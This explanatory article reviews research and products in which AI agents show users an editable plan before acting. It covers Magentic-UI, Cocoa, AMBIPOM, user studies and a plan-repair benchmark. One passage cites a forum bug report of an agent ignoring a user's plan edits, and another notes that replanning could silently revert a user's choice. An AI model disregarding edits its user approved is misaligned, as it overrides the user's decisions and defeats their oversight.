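# Reviewing and editing an AI agent's plan before it acts

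## What plan review is and why it is expected to help

Some AI agents offer plan review, in which the agent lists the steps it proposes to take before starting a task and waits for the user to change or accept them. The hope is that users have more control when they can correct the plan before the agent acts than when they find out afterwards what it did.

An agent here is a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that carries out a task using tools such as a web browser, a code interpreter or a booking service. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), which describes a research prototype from Microsoft, gives an example. A user asks the agent to buy a charger for a Surface laptop. The agent reasonably proposes finding one on Amazon, but the user knows that Microsoft, which makes the Surface, officially sells the charger only on its own site.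 The user changes the shop in the plan and accepts it before the agent opens a browser.

The plan here is the list of steps in words, and an action is one concrete operation, such as a click, a typed search or a payment. A step like "find the charger" may take a dozen actions, which Magentic-UI groups under that step's heading. Other systems tie steps and actions together more tightly. In the experimental assistant built for *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), a study of user trust, each main step became exactly one action, so a step that needed two could lose one. In both designs, the user approves the written steps and the agent then turns them into actions.

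### Agents that plan first and agents that do not

Some agents have no plan to show. In the ReAct design (short for "reason and act"), the model writes a line of reasoning, takes an action, reads the result and then reasons about what to do next. *Towards Semantic-based Agent Communication Networks* (2026) describes this as interleaving, with each observation feeding directly into the next step. A ReAct agent sent to buy the charger would run a search, look at the results and pick one. A user watching it wouldn't know it had chosen Amazon until the Amazon page opened.

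A plan-then-execute agent writes its whole list of steps before its first action. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) compares this with ReAct, in which the agent chooses each action after seeing the previous result. A ReAct agent can change direction after an unexpected result, but it is short-sighted, can get stuck in loops, and costs more because every model call includes the entire history so far. Planning once is cheaper and lets independent steps run in parallel, but one early failure can make the rest of the plan useless. Many systems therefore allow replanning, which means changing the remaining steps after execution has begun. A common hybrid plans at a high level and runs a ReAct loop inside each step. A user who reviews a hybrid agent's plan to buy a charger settles which shop to use, but the agent still chooses the charger during execution.

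Planning first appeals to users because they can see the whole course of action in writing before anything happens. He and colleagues expected that separating planning from execution would make the task clearer, reduce the mental effort of following it, and give users an overview of the agent's approach. In *Cocoa*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026) object to keeping the stages strictly apart because plans often need to change in light of what the completed steps reveal, such as that Microsoft's shop is out of chargers. Their system, a document editor for scientists, lets people move back and forth between co-planning, where user and agent settle the steps together, and co-execution, where they share the work of carrying out the steps and the user can correct intermediate results.

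### What plan review is not

Agents involve their users in other ways too, and the charger helps to keep these apart.

Clarifying questions can't replace plan review, because they help the agent understand the request but don't show the user what the agent will do. Asking which Surface model the user has is one example. Mozannar and colleagues include such questions in "co-planning", and Magentic-UI asks them before drafting a plan when a request looks unclear. But in their own example, the request for a charger is clear, and only the way of fulfilling it is open. An agent that sees no ambiguity has no reason to ask before going to Amazon.

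Action approval comes later, during execution, and concerns a single action. The agent has filled in the order form and asks the user to approve or reject the order. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT should ask for confirmation before anything that may be hard to undo or that creates a financial, legal or other real-world commitment, and users should check the website, the item and the price before they agree. A careful user could still notice at this point that the agent chose the wrong shop, but the agent has already searched there, and rejecting the order doesn't tell it where to go instead.

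The user can also take over the browser, do part of the work by hand and give control back. In Magentic-UI, people can do this at any time, for instance to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. OpenAI gave its ChatGPT agent a similar takeover mode and recommended it for entering passwords and other private details because, it said, the system captured no screenshots while the user was in control. Takeover changes who performs an action but can leave the plan unchanged.

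One current product contains both plan review and action approval, in different versions of the same panel. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* covers a browser extension that runs the company's Claude models. In manual mode, the classic side panel presents a plan that names the websites Claude will use and the approach it will follow, and the user approves it or sends it back for changes. The newer panel has no plan. Claude may ask a question or two, and in manual mode it then requests approval before each action. The newer panel's default, moreover, is an automatic mode in which Claude checks its own actions for safety and interrupts the user only when needed. (None of these modes would complete the charger order, because Anthropic bars Claude in Chrome from making purchases.)

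### Where the idea came from and who uses it

The idea of plan review is older than language models. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Eric Horvitz (1999) argued for combining automated services with direct user control, while others were debating which of the two to pursue. His LookOut program inferred a likely meeting from an email, filled in a calendar entry and let the user edit it before saving.

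Several products now do something similar with an agent's plan. ChatGPT's deep research feature, which searches many sources and writes a report, drafts a research plan that the user can modify before the search begins, according to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*. Gemini's equivalent has an "Edit plan" button, according to Google's *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps*. Among programming tools, Cursor's *Plan Mode* produces an editable plan before the agent writes code. Cursor recommends it for complex or unclear work and says users can skip it for quick changes and familiar tasks. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a plan mode that ordinarily blocks changes to the user's source files until the user approves a plan, but users have to choose this mode. On most paid subscriptions for individuals and teams, sessions start in an automatic mode where a second model reviews actions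 in the user's place, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

### Why it should help

Mozannar and colleagues expect the effort of reviewing a plan at the start to save more effort later. Their agents may run for a few minutes to several hours, so finding a misunderstanding before the run wastes much less time than finding it afterward. JetBrains, which makes the programming agent Junie, similarly tells its customers that adjusting a plan is much faster than reverting code that doesn't do what they wanted. Mozannar and colleagues also propose four benefits of plan review, all as hypotheses.

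First, a plan can expose an ambiguous request. If the user wanted a car charger and the plan has the agent comparing wall chargers, the user can see the mismatch before the agent acts. Horvitz made a more general point in *Reflections on Challenges and Promises of Mixed-Initiative Interaction* (2007) that people who work together need a common understanding of their goals and of who contributes what, and when.

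Plan review also lets users add what they know, even when there is no confusion about the task. In the charger example, the user knows something about where to shop and can put it in the plan.

Users may also plan better than the agent in some domains. A user who has bought the wrong charger before might insert a step to check the connector before comparing prices. How long this benefit lasts depends on how fast agents improve. Feng and colleagues think larger models may not be enough in fields such as scientific research, because so much of the relevant skill is tacit and poorly documented in training data. That argument looks weak for shopping. The user's knowledge of their own circumstances seems a more durable reason for review. A better agent could find out for itself where Microsoft sells its chargers, but it could not guess that the user has store credit there.

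Finally, plan review is meant to let users oversee an agent with less monitoring. A user who has read the plan knows roughly what to expect and can check in from time to time instead of watching every click. Magentic-UI helps with this by displaying a progress bar for the plan's steps.

He et al. suggest that editing a plan resembles debugging a program, and that debugging puts people in a critical frame of mind. They therefore hypothesised that users who edit plans would judge them more accurately and that the task would go better.

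### The argument, premise by premise

Put together, the case for plan review as a form of real control rests on five premises:

1. Users examine the plan before they accept it.
2. They can see what is wrong with it.
3. Their edits improve it.
4. The agent then follows the edited plan.
5. Approving the plan does not make users careless about what comes afterwards.

Review corrects a mistake in the plan only if the first four conditions all hold. For illustration, if each held 90% of the time, independently of the others, review would correct only about two in three mistakes (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66).

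The charger example shows how each could fail. A user in a hurry may press "accept" without reading. A user who does read the plan sees "find charger on Amazon", which looks reasonable unless they already know about Microsoft's shop. An edit can also make the plan worse, for example if the user misremembers and sends the agent to a shop that does not stock the charger.

Plan review also assumes that the agent will follow the edited plan. In *Models ignore manual plan edits*, a bug report on Cursor's user forum, a user describes correcting some wrong file locations in a plan, after which the agent put the files in the old locations anyway. One complaint is not enough to establish how common this is, but it shows that the instructions an agent acts on can differ from the plan the user sees. Replanning can also undo an edit. If a user changes the shop in a plan from Amazon to Microsoft's and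 the item is out of stock there, the agent may go back to Amazon without asking.

The premise about carelessness is hard to reconcile with the fourth benefit. If plan review is meant to let people monitor less, the question is whether they cut back by more than the plan justifies. In some products, users choose how closely to monitor the work with the same click that approves the plan. In Claude Code, for example, the options include approving the plan and continuing in automatic mode, or approving it and reviewing each edit by hand. Users make this choice before any of the work has been done, when the plan looks most convincing.

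### Trust, reliance and complacency

Research on these premises borrows its vocabulary from older work on automation, where trust and reliance mean different things. Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by asking people what they believe about a system. Reliance is behaviour, meaning what people let the system do and whether they step in. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, a review of the field, concluded that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex for people to understand completely, which describes most agents fairly well. But the two don't always match. A user may say that the charger plan looks fine and still watch the checkout page, perhaps because it is their money. Another may doubt the plan and accept it anyway to get the job over with.

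Researchers want people's trust to be calibrated, meaning that people trust a plan or result when it is right and distrust it when it is wrong. To score this, He and colleagues asked participants whether they trusted that carrying out the plan would give a correct outcome, and separately had experts rate the plan from 1 to 5, where 5 meant that it covered every requirement and supplied every necessary detail. A participant scored 1 for trusting a plan rated 5 or for distrusting a plan rated lower, and 0 otherwise. The measure is clear but coarse, because a plan with one missing detail counts the same as a hopeless one, and a person who distrusts everything gets full marks whenever the plans are rated below 5.

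Complacency means checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants because it seems reliable. Glancing only occasionally at an agent that almost never goes wrong is therefore not complacent. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes a related problem, automation bias, as deferring to a system's output even when contrary evidence is available. For example, a complacent user approves the change to Microsoft's shop and never looks at the browser again, while a user with automation bias sees an Amazon page in the browser and assumes the agent had a reason.

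## How an editable plan is shown, changed and returned to the agent

A user who wants the charger from Microsoft's shop has to find "Amazon" in the plan, change it and send the change back to the agent. How easy this is depends on the plan's format and how the software handles edits, both of which vary considerably between designs.

### Four formats for a plan

Magentic-UI, a prototype made up of a team of agents, writes its plans as short lists of steps. A lead agent, the Orchestrator, drafts the plan and assigns the work. Each step has three fields: the agent that will do it, a title and some details. Mozannar and colleagues give the example of a request for a spreadsheet of the latest papers on computer-using agents. In step 1, WebSurfer, which operates the browser, searches an archive by keyword and collects information about the papers. In step 2, Coder, which writes and runs programs,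 creates a file listing each paper's title, authors, date, abstract and link. The median plan had two steps on three of the four sets of test tasks, although some plans had as many as nine.

In their study of user trust, Gaole He and colleagues used plans numbered in up to three levels. Step 1 is a main step, 1.1 adds a detail to it, and 1.1.1 adds a detail to that. Each main step becomes one action. One of the study's tasks was to buy euros and then sell dollars, and if a plan put both trades under step 1, the agent, which ran on the already dated GPT-3.5-turbo, might lose one of them, even though the plan would read well. The researchers call this a "grammar error". To fix it, their editor has a "Split step" button, which cuts a main step in two at a chosen point and renumbers what follows. The user then writes the new step's heading. Another button lists every action the agent can perform.

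Cocoa puts the plan inside a document that the scientist is already writing. The user highlights a question in the text, and the agent offers several plans for answering it. The plan the user picks appears as a bulleted list, which they can edit like any other list in the document. Each step also has a toggle that assigns it to the agent or to the user. In the example from Feng and colleagues, a fictional researcher assigns a broad literature search to the agent and the choice of starting papers to herself, and the agent stops when it reaches her step. Magentic-UI can also pass work to the user, but its Orchestrator decides when, and it is instructed to try the other agents first. Feng and colleagues borrowed Cocoa's design from computational notebooks, in which data scientists divide an analysis into blocks of code that they can edit and rerun one at a time.

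AMBIPOM, a prototype presented in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (Zeyu He, Kim and colleagues, 2026), draws the plan as a graph. Each box is a subtask, and an arrow from one box to another means the second needs a result from the first. Each box contains a description of the task, the names of its inputs and outputs, and one of four specialist agents, for code, mathematics, web search or common sense. The arrows never form a loop. If no path of arrows connects two boxes, neither has to wait for the other, which a numbered list can't show.

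### Plans that are easy to read and plans that can express more

Mozannar and colleagues describe the choice of format as a trade-off between ease of understanding and flexibility. A plan written as a Python program could use loops, conditions and anything else the language allows, but most people buying a charger couldn't check it. They chose a sequence of sentences, which almost anyone can read and edit. A user can still add a condition to a step, such as "if Microsoft's shop is out of stock, ask me", but unlike a condition in code, it takes effect only if the agent reads the sentence correctly and acts on it.

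A plan written in plain language can still be hard to read. In a study by the same team, five of the 12 people who tried Magentic-UI found its plans wordy, with several ideas packed into one step. This may be because the lists are so short that each step has to hold more detail.

Layout also affects how easily a user can review a plan. Many programming agents run in a terminal, a text-only window where the plan's steps scroll past mixed with the agent's reasoning. *AgentClick* (2026) describes a review tool that shows each step on its own card in a browser before execution begins. Labels on the cards distinguish file operations, code execution and other kinds of action, so a user can skim the harmless steps and read more carefully those that need attention.

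A list mostly leaves out which steps depend on which. Suppose a plan for choosing a laptop charger has one step to check the laptop's connector and a later step to compare chargers that fit. If the user deletes the first step, the second still reads well, but the agent no longer has the connector type it needs to tell which chargers fit. Cocoa tries to detect when an edit breaks later steps in this way. For example, if the user changes a step to produce a list of authors instead of papers, a following step that searches for similar papers no longer makes sense. Cocoa then removes the later steps and writes new ones. This saves the user from repairing the plan by hand, but it also gives them new steps to review.

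In a graph, the same deletion would leave an input of the comparison step with no arrow leading to it. The user could see the gap if they looked. Zeyu He and colleagues recommend that future systems check for such gaps and warn about them.

The greater precision of a graph also allows new kinds of error. Zeyu He and colleagues had three language models write plans for 200 questions each. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 51 faulty plans and another 16 that the software couldn't read, GPT-4o-mini produced 28 faulty plans, and the newer GPT-5-mini produced only five. Most faults were bad links between steps or mismatched inputs and outputs, and few were in the overall logic. A plan in ordinary sentences has no variable names to mismatch, so users have to check a graph for some errors that its format makes possible.

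### From proposal to replanning in Magentic-UI

In Magentic-UI, the Orchestrator first drafts a plan, and it can search the web or look up a plan saved from an earlier task to do so. The user can then add, delete, edit or regenerate steps, or write a message about them, according to *Magentic-UI, an experimental human-centered web agent*, the Microsoft Research post that introduced the prototype in May 2025. For the charger request, the user could make the correction by typing over "Amazon" in the plan or by writing "use Microsoft's own shop".

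Either way, the correction goes back through the language model. Mozannar and colleagues explain that the Orchestrator takes the edited plan and any comments and generates an updated plan for the user to review. The user can repeat this as often as they like. Regenerating the plan is useful if a later step mentions Amazon's checkout, because the model can fix that too. But the model could also alter something the user wanted to keep, so the user needs to read the latest version carefully. Execution begins only when the user presses the accept button or types "accept".

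From then on, the Orchestrator keeps the plan and a counter that marks the current step. It works in rounds, and begins each one by writing a progress ledger, a short assessment of how the task is going. The ledger settles three matters in a fixed order:

1. Does the plan need replacing? If so, the Orchestrator returns to planning with the user.
2. If not, is the current step complete? If it is, the counter moves on, and after the last step the Orchestrator writes its final answer.
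3. Which agent should act now, and on what instruction? The Orchestrator sends the instruction, waits for the reply and starts the next round.

Every round, the Orchestrator therefore interprets the current step rather than running it as a command. It writes a new instruction and decides who should carry it out, even though the plan already names an agent. An edit affects the browser only if the model carries it over into those instructions. This seems to work some of the time. Of the 12 participants, four said that Magentic-UI followed plans faithfully, while three were disappointed that it had not taken up their changes. The study can't establish how often an accepted edit gets lost, because it had few participants and reports their comments rather than counts of edits followed and ignored.

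If the plan stops working, perhaps because a website is unreachable, the Orchestrator can write a new one, but it needs the user's permission before following the new plan. The user would therefore see any proposal to go back to Amazon and could refuse it. *Plover* (2026) describes a related safeguard that keeps a proposed revision separate from the current plan until the user commits to it.

Magentic-UI can replan often. Mozannar and colleagues ran it without a user on WebGames, a set of 53 browser puzzles that reveal a password when solved, and it replanned in 52.9% of them. On similarly difficult tasks, a user would have a second plan to review about half the time. The rate is probably lower on ordinary tasks, because Magentic-UI kept trying each puzzle until it had the password. Most ordinary tasks have no such signal, so the agent must decide when to stop.

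Some programming agents have a simpler handover. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent that writes its plan to a file. Much as in Claude Code, the user can approve the plan and choose whether to review each code edit, or send the plan back with comments. There is no option to rewrite a step by hand. After approval, the software copies the steps into a to-do list, which the agent uses to work through the plan and report its progress.

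MagenticLite, Microsoft's successor to Magentic-UI, came out in May 2026 and runs on small models. It plans incrementally so that it can correct its course during long tasks, according to Microsoft Research's *MagenticLite, MagenticBrain, Fara1.5*. The team's list of features it kept includes the view of the agent's reasoning and actions, the option to take control and the approval of critical actions, but not the plan editor. Magentic-UI is still available, and Microsoft's *MagenticLite* project page describes it as optimised for frontier models.

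### Three choices when changing a graph

AMBIPOM gives users more ways to change a plan than Magentic-UI does, and Zeyu He and colleagues sort them along three axes:

- **Mode:** the user edits the graph directly or describes the change in text.
- **Scope:** the change applies to the whole plan or to a part that the user has selected.
- **Level:** the change is a small operation, such as adding or deleting one step, or a larger one, such as merging several steps into one or splitting one into several.

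They then write plan revision as a formula with three cases, where P₀ is the current plan, P′ the revised plan, S₀ the selected part, and Δ the change the user makes or describes.

- Direct edits: P′ = apply_ops(P₀, Δ)
- Text feedback on the whole plan: P′ = planner(P₀, Δ)
- Text feedback on a selected part: P′ = planner(S₀, Δ) ⊕ (P₀ \ S₀)

In the first case, ordinary software applies the user's edits exactly, without a language model. In the second, the planner, a language model, uses the whole plan and the comment to write a new plan. In the third, the planner receives only the selected part and rewrites it. P₀ \ S₀ is the rest of the plan, and ⊕ means joining the rewritten part back onto it.

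Level has no separate term because a merge is just a larger Δ. AMBIPOM also has automatic merge and split buttons. The language model works out the operation and ordinary software applies it, so the user gets help with the tedious part while keeping control of the rest of the plan.

A question that Zeyu He and colleagues gave participants shows how the methods differ. Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which raise its value by 150%. How much profit does he make? Suppose a two-step plan first calculates the new value, $200,000, and then subtracts the purchase price to get a profit of $120,000, leaving out the cost of the repairs.

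To fix this by hand, the user adds a step that combines the purchase price and the repair bill into a total cost of $130,000. They then draw an arrow from this step to the profit step, and change the profit step to subtract the total cost instead of the purchase price. The answer is now $70,000, which is correct. The software makes only the changes the user makes, so it won't add the arrow if the user forgets it.

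Alternatively, the user can type "subtract the repair costs too" and have the planner regenerate the whole plan. The planner might add the same third step or put the extra subtraction into the existing profit step. It might also reword the first step unnecessarily. Editing this way is much less work for the user but leaves more to check afterwards.

### Testing repairs to broken plans

To test how well a language model revises plans, Zeyu He and colleagues built a benchmark from 200 correct plans, each with at least five steps and five arrows. Fifty were for arithmetic problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions. The other 150 were for questions that require looking things up, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 drafted and the researchers checked. They damaged the plans in up to seven ways, such as by removing a step or splitting one in two, which gave them 1,150 broken plans with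 known repairs.

Each broken plan came with an instruction describing how to reverse the damage, so the planner, GPT-4o, never had to work out what was wrong. For selected-part feedback, the benchmark also supplied the correct selection. A real user's comment may be vaguer or mistaken, so the benchmark measures how well a model carries out a good correction, not whether people can supply one.

The researchers compared regenerating the whole plan with regenerating only the selected part. On the arithmetic plans, they also tried a third method, the edit sequence, in which the model reads the whole plan but writes a series of small edits for ordinary software to apply.

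Selected-part feedback left every step outside the selection intact, because the planner can't rewrite those steps. Even the whole-plan method preserved between 97% and 100% of the steps that should have stayed the same, depending on the type of repair. With clear instructions and plans of this size, the risk of regenerating a whole plan looks small, though one of the 13 people in AMBIPOM's user study avoided doing so for fear of wrecking the plan.

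Keeping the rest of the plan intact is of little use if the repaired plan gives the wrong answer. The researchers ran the repaired plans for the arithmetic problems and checked the answers. The table shows the share that were correct, including for a variant of selected-part feedback in which the planner can read the rest of the plan but not change it.

| Repair needed | Whole plan | Selected part | Selected part, rest visible | Edit sequence |
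|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a step | 0.860 | 0.128 | 0.378 | 0.268 |
| Change a description | 0.860 | 0.900 | 0.880 | 0.907 |
| Change the agent | 0.860 | 0.800 | 0.720 | 0.860 |
| Merge consecutive steps | 0.860 | 0.857 | 0.900 | 0.370 |
| Merge parallel steps | 0.760 | 0.020 | 0.400 | 0.167 |
| **Average** | **0.840** | **0.545** | **0.657** | **0.553** |

Regenerating the whole plan did far better on average than the other methods, though they did slightly better at changing a description. Selected-part feedback did about as well as regenerating the whole plan at merging consecutive steps, but it did very poorly at adding a step or merging parallel ones.

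Even a perfect repair would probably not have scored 1. When the only fault was the choice of agent, the edit sequences restored the original plans almost exactly, but only 86% of the answers were correct. The remaining errors presumably arose when GPT-4o-mini carried out the steps.

The comparison also overstates the accuracy of the edit sequences, because it leaves out any revision that the software could not apply. Of the 250 edit sequences, 53 contained an invalid operation. If those count as wrong answers, the average accuracy falls from 0.553 to about 0.44. The same adjustment lowers the average for selected-part feedback much less.

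### Why local repairs fail at the join

AMBIPOM tells the planner to keep the inputs and outputs that cross the boundary of a selected part exactly as they were, so that the steps on either side can still use them. This works if the user wants to reword a step, but it is a serious restriction if the repair requires a new connection to a step outside the selection.

In the house example, suppose the user selects only the first step, which calculates the new value, and asks for the total cost as well. The planner can add a step that calculates the $130,000 cost. But the profit step is outside the selection and still subtracts the $80,000 purchase price, so the answer remains $120,000 even though the rewritten part fits the rest of the plan.

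The user would do better to select the profit step. The planner could then change the subtraction, but its prompt might not include the $50,000 repair bill, because it leaves out the rest of the plan and the earlier conversation. The user would have to put the figure in the comment. Zeyu He and colleagues withheld this context because irrelevant detail made the model more likely to break the required format.

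Merging parallel steps can cause the same problem. Two parallel steps may each send a result to the next step. If the merged step should send only one, the next step has to change too, and it may be outside the selection.

Across all 1,150 broken plans, revised parts failed to rejoin the plan only 28 times, and 26 of those failures were in repairs that added a step. Much more often, the revised part rejoined but the plan was still wrong. Among the arithmetic plans that needed an extra step and passed the check, only 12.8% gave the right answer. The check tests whether the inputs and outputs at the boundary are compatible, but not whether the plan solves the problem.

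Letting the planner read the rest of the plan raised accuracy from 0.128 to 0.378 for adding a step and from 0.020 to 0.400 for merging parallel steps, so missing information was part of the problem. The fixed boundary probably explains much of the remaining gap, although the researchers found no easy remedy. When they let the planner change the boundary, fewer parts failed to rejoin, but average accuracy dropped to 0.187, or 0.506 with the rest of the plan visible. They attribute the drop to changes that could now spread through the connections into parts of the plan that should have stayed as they were.

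Edit sequences go wrong because the model, although it can see the whole plan, has to keep track of how each edit changes it. To merge two steps, it may need to create a new step, redirect several arrows and delete the old steps. If it deletes a step and then tries to connect something to it, the sequence is invalid. Only 54% of the sequences for merging consecutive steps were valid. However, the method records every change, which makes it easier for a user to find where a revision went wrong.

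GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a stronger planner would probably lose track less often. But when a user gives feedback on a selected part of the plan, even a better model can't use a repair bill it hasn't been shown or change a step it isn't allowed to edit.

Small edits can work better than regeneration in other kinds of plan. *Bloom* (2025) describes an exercise coach with a chatbot that can add or delete workouts in a weekly plan. Its designers found such edits more reliable than having the model generate a replacement plan, probably because Thursday's swim doesn't need a result from Tuesday's run, so changing one workout requires few changes to the others. A shopping plan is somewhere in between, since changing the preferred colour of a charger affects one step, but changing the shop may affect the search, the delivery options and the payment.

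Zeyu He and colleagues also tried to repair 51 faulty plans that GPT-3.5 Turbo had produced on its own. GPT-5.4 simulated the user and wrote the feedback. Feedback on the whole plan led to correct answers for 20 of the 51 plans, while feedback on a selected part led to a correct answer for one. This test was harder than the benchmark because the simulated user had to find the faults before asking for a repair. Many of the plans had several interrelated faults, often in different places, so a repair confined to one part could easily miss some.

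## How often users edit plans and what they change

Studies of plan review differ in whether they report the share of users who edit, the share of plans edited or the share of steps changed. All three are fair measures of how often users edit, but they can give very different figures. Suppose ten people each review ten plans of ten steps, and each person changes one step in one plan. All of the people have edited a plan, but they have changed only 10% of the plans and 1% of the steps.

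Edit rates matter to the case for plan review because a user who changes a step has at least looked at it. A user who accepts a plan unchanged may have read every line and agreed, or may have approved it without looking. The edit rate is therefore a minimum for the share of users who examined their plans, and the true figure could be much higher.

### People, plans and steps in one study

Gaole He and colleagues recruited 248 people online for a study of user trust. Of these, 121 could edit the AI agent's plans, and the rest had to accept them as written. Each of the 121 reviewed six plans for everyday tasks, such as repaying a credit card, booking a television repair and arranging a trip to Japan, and 104 of them (86%) changed at least one plan.

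Gaole He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) counted participants as editors if they made at least one change to one plan, but didn't report how many of the 726 plans people changed. The share could be anywhere from 14%, if each of the 104 editors changed one plan, to 86%, if each changed all six. They also recorded how participants used the interface and released a *User Interaction Dataset*, so the raw data may show the actual share.

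They did count how often people used three of the editing buttons: 394 deletions, 183 additions and 126 splits, or 703 in all. That is almost one per plan, but many plans may have had none. Only 90 people used the buttons, about eight times each on average, and someone trimming a long plan could make all eight edits to it.

The six plans have 87 numbered lines in total, including the details under each main step, so the 121 participants saw 10,527 lines and pressed a button about seven times per hundred lines. This rate is rough because deleting a main step also removes the details beneath it, so one press can delete several lines. The count of button presses also leaves out changes made by typing into a step, which is how 14 of the 104 editors must have done all their editing.

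| What is counted | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| People who changed at least one plan | 104 of 121 | 86% |
| Plans changed | between 104 and 624 of 726 | 14% to 86% |
| Button presses per numbered line | 703 for 10,527 lines | 7 per 100 |
| Button presses per main step | 703 for 2,299 main steps | 31 per 100 |

The last row divides the same 703 presses by main steps only, of which the six plans have 19. The smaller denominator more than quadruples the rate, although users' behaviour is the same.

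Users deleted steps twice as often as they added them. Some deletions were justified, since the television repair plan ended with a step to notify the user, which matched none of the agent's available actions, and the researchers expected people to delete it or override it later. Users may have deleted other steps because the plans were long, as one participant complained that they were far too detailed. Deleting is also the easiest edit because it takes one click, whereas adding a step means choosing its number and writing it.

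Some of the 703 presses probably did little to change the plan's content. Participants asked for an undo button and a way to drag steps into a different order. Without these, moving a step or restoring one deleted by mistake could take a deletion and an addition, which would add two presses to the count.

The counts also leave out some heavy editors. The researchers excluded four people who ended up with more than three low-quality plans. Only one of the six plans was low-quality at the start, so each of these people must have made at least three worse by editing them.

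### Half or more of the steps left alone

In their laboratory study of Cocoa, the document editor for scientists, Feng and colleagues counted steps. Sixteen researchers in computer science and nearby fields, nearly all of them PhD students, used it on an open question from one of their own projects. The agent ran on GPT-4o. Between them they completed 86 plan steps, and along the way they made 28 edits to the wording of steps, reassigned 15 steps between themselves and the agent, added 12 and deleted four. The 28 edits come to 32.6% of the steps, which is the figure in the paper's text. (Its table misprints this as 36.5%.)

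Feng and colleagues conclude that participants accepted most steps as the agent proposed them. Most steps did keep their wording, and most kept their assignment, but it is less clear that most kept both. If no step was both reworded and reassigned, the changes affected 43 steps, exactly half. The share of steps that kept both is therefore between half and two-thirds.

The figures of a third of steps reworded and seven button presses per hundred lines aren't directly comparable, because the units differ in size. A step in Cocoa is a substantial piece of work, such as searching for papers on a topic. Many of the lines in Gaole He and colleagues' plans are as small as "Confirm successful login", and few people would have an opinion on those.

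Some of the 28 edits came after the agent had started. Many participants ran one step, looked at the result and rewrote the next. One read the agent's summaries of papers, then added a step asking it to suggest what to pursue next. So the share of steps that people reworded before seeing any results is probably lower than 32.6%. Participants also probably had less to correct because they had picked their plan from several at the start.

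Most reassignments moved steps from the researchers to the agent. Cocoa assigned some of the harder thinking to the researchers by default, but most of them handed even those steps to the agent. One was curious how it would do, and another thought there wasn't time to do the steps personally. Using the plan editor to give up control is legitimate, but it isn't the use its advocates have in mind.

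Seven of the same researchers then used Cocoa for a week on their own projects and kept more of the work for themselves, including strategic decisions, close reading, experiments and writing arguments. One often kept the last step, the project's main innovation, because nobody had done it before and the researcher didn't trust the agent with it. Feng and colleagues don't report edit counts for that week, so it isn't known whether people also reworded more steps once the novelty had worn off.

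### Preferences added to Magentic-UI's plans

The user study of Magentic-UI gives a better idea of why people edit, although it has no edit rate. Mozannar and colleagues observed 12 people for an hour each. All had some familiarity with agents, and ten had used a research agent in the previous 30 days, but none had used Magentic-UI. After an introduction and two practice tasks, each participant ran three tasks at the same time:

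- ordering a Hawaiian pizza from a named restaurant
- collecting every tuna appetiser on a recipe site into an alphabetical file
- working out what a family of four would save on four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes

The researchers chose tasks that needed checking and were likely to involve the system's review features. Participants talked through what they were doing, tried a task of their own if time allowed, and then filled out questionnaires and were interviewed.

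The paper cites seven of the 12 participants as editing a plan before it ran, usually to add subjective preferences. A plan for ordering pizza, for example, can be free of errors and still leave out something the customer cares about. The other five participants may have edited plans too, since the paper lists participants in support of an observation and doesn't tally every edit. Four participants found it easy to express what they wanted in a plan, and another found editing the agent's draft easier than writing a plan from scratch.

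One participant had been "generally quite lenient on the plans" because they lacked an exact mental model of a system they were using for the first time. This makes plans hard to review, since a step such as "find all the tuna appetisers" looks complete unless the reader knows how the agent browses. Four participants, including this one, were disappointed when Magentic-UI collected only the options visible at first and did not scroll down for the rest. A plan of two or three steps would not have warned them, and those who found the plans wordy would probably not have wanted more detail.

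Seven participants are cited as editing the plan before the run, and ten as changing it while the agent was working, with mixed success. Four of those ten had not edited it beforehand, and only the lenient participant appears in neither group. Participants explained that neither people nor AI can anticipate everything that will matter to a decision. If so, even a careful review before the start catches only the preferences the user has thought of by then.

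To make later changes easier, four people wanted to be able to go back to a completed step, change it and rerun the task from there. Four wanted a third option besides yes and no when the agent asked them to approve an action, and three wanted changes to the plan to be more visible. Three found it excessive to have to approve the revised plan after they had asked for a change. That approval lets users catch mistakes the model made in the revision, so removing it would save a click but risk letting those mistakes through.

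Five participants also wanted more clarifying questions when a task was vague. One suggested that an agent recommending restaurants might ask about budget and whether the user is vegan. If an agent did this well, users would edit fewer of its plans because they would already have stated their preferences. A low edit rate can therefore result from good questions as well as from users' inattention.

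Participants also controlled the agent in ways other than editing its plan. Eight of the 12 intervened in the browser or the running task because the agent was slow, and seven because it seemed to have made a mistake. Three valued stepping in as an easier way to express what they wanted and make decisions themselves. Six thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, while four specifically wanted to approve payments. Participants rated the system as fairly usable, at 74.6 out of 100 on a standard scale, but only five agreed that they would like to use it frequently.

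### Repairs in AMBIPOM

Zeyu He and colleagues studied AMBIPOM, which draws plans as graphs. They gave 13 volunteers from one industrial research lab ready-made plans that could contain errors, and asked them to revise the plans and produce correct answers. Because the participants were asked to edit, an edit rate would mean little. The study is more useful for understanding how people repair plans.

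All 13 participants used language models daily or constantly. Each answered eight questions, such as the distance between the birthplaces of two basketball players or the average number of chapters in the *Harry Potter* books. They answered four questions with a basic version of the software, which let them edit the graph by hand or comment on the whole plan. They answered the other four with the full version, which also let them comment on a selected part and merge or split steps, by hand or automatically. Seven people started with the full version and six with the basic one. The planner was again GPT-4o.

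Ten of the 13 expert users inspected the plan first. They went through the graph step by step, removed what they thought unnecessary and ran the plan once it seemed good enough. The other three did not begin by reading it closely, although they knew that it might be faulty and that their job was to correct it. They ran it early and used the failures to find what to fix. This is a sensible way to debug arithmetic, where a wrong answer does no harm, but it would be a poor way to check a plan for ordering a pizza, because running it could place the wrong order.

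After the first run, both groups worked in much the same way. They made broad changes by writing to the planner, edited the details by hand and ran the plan again.

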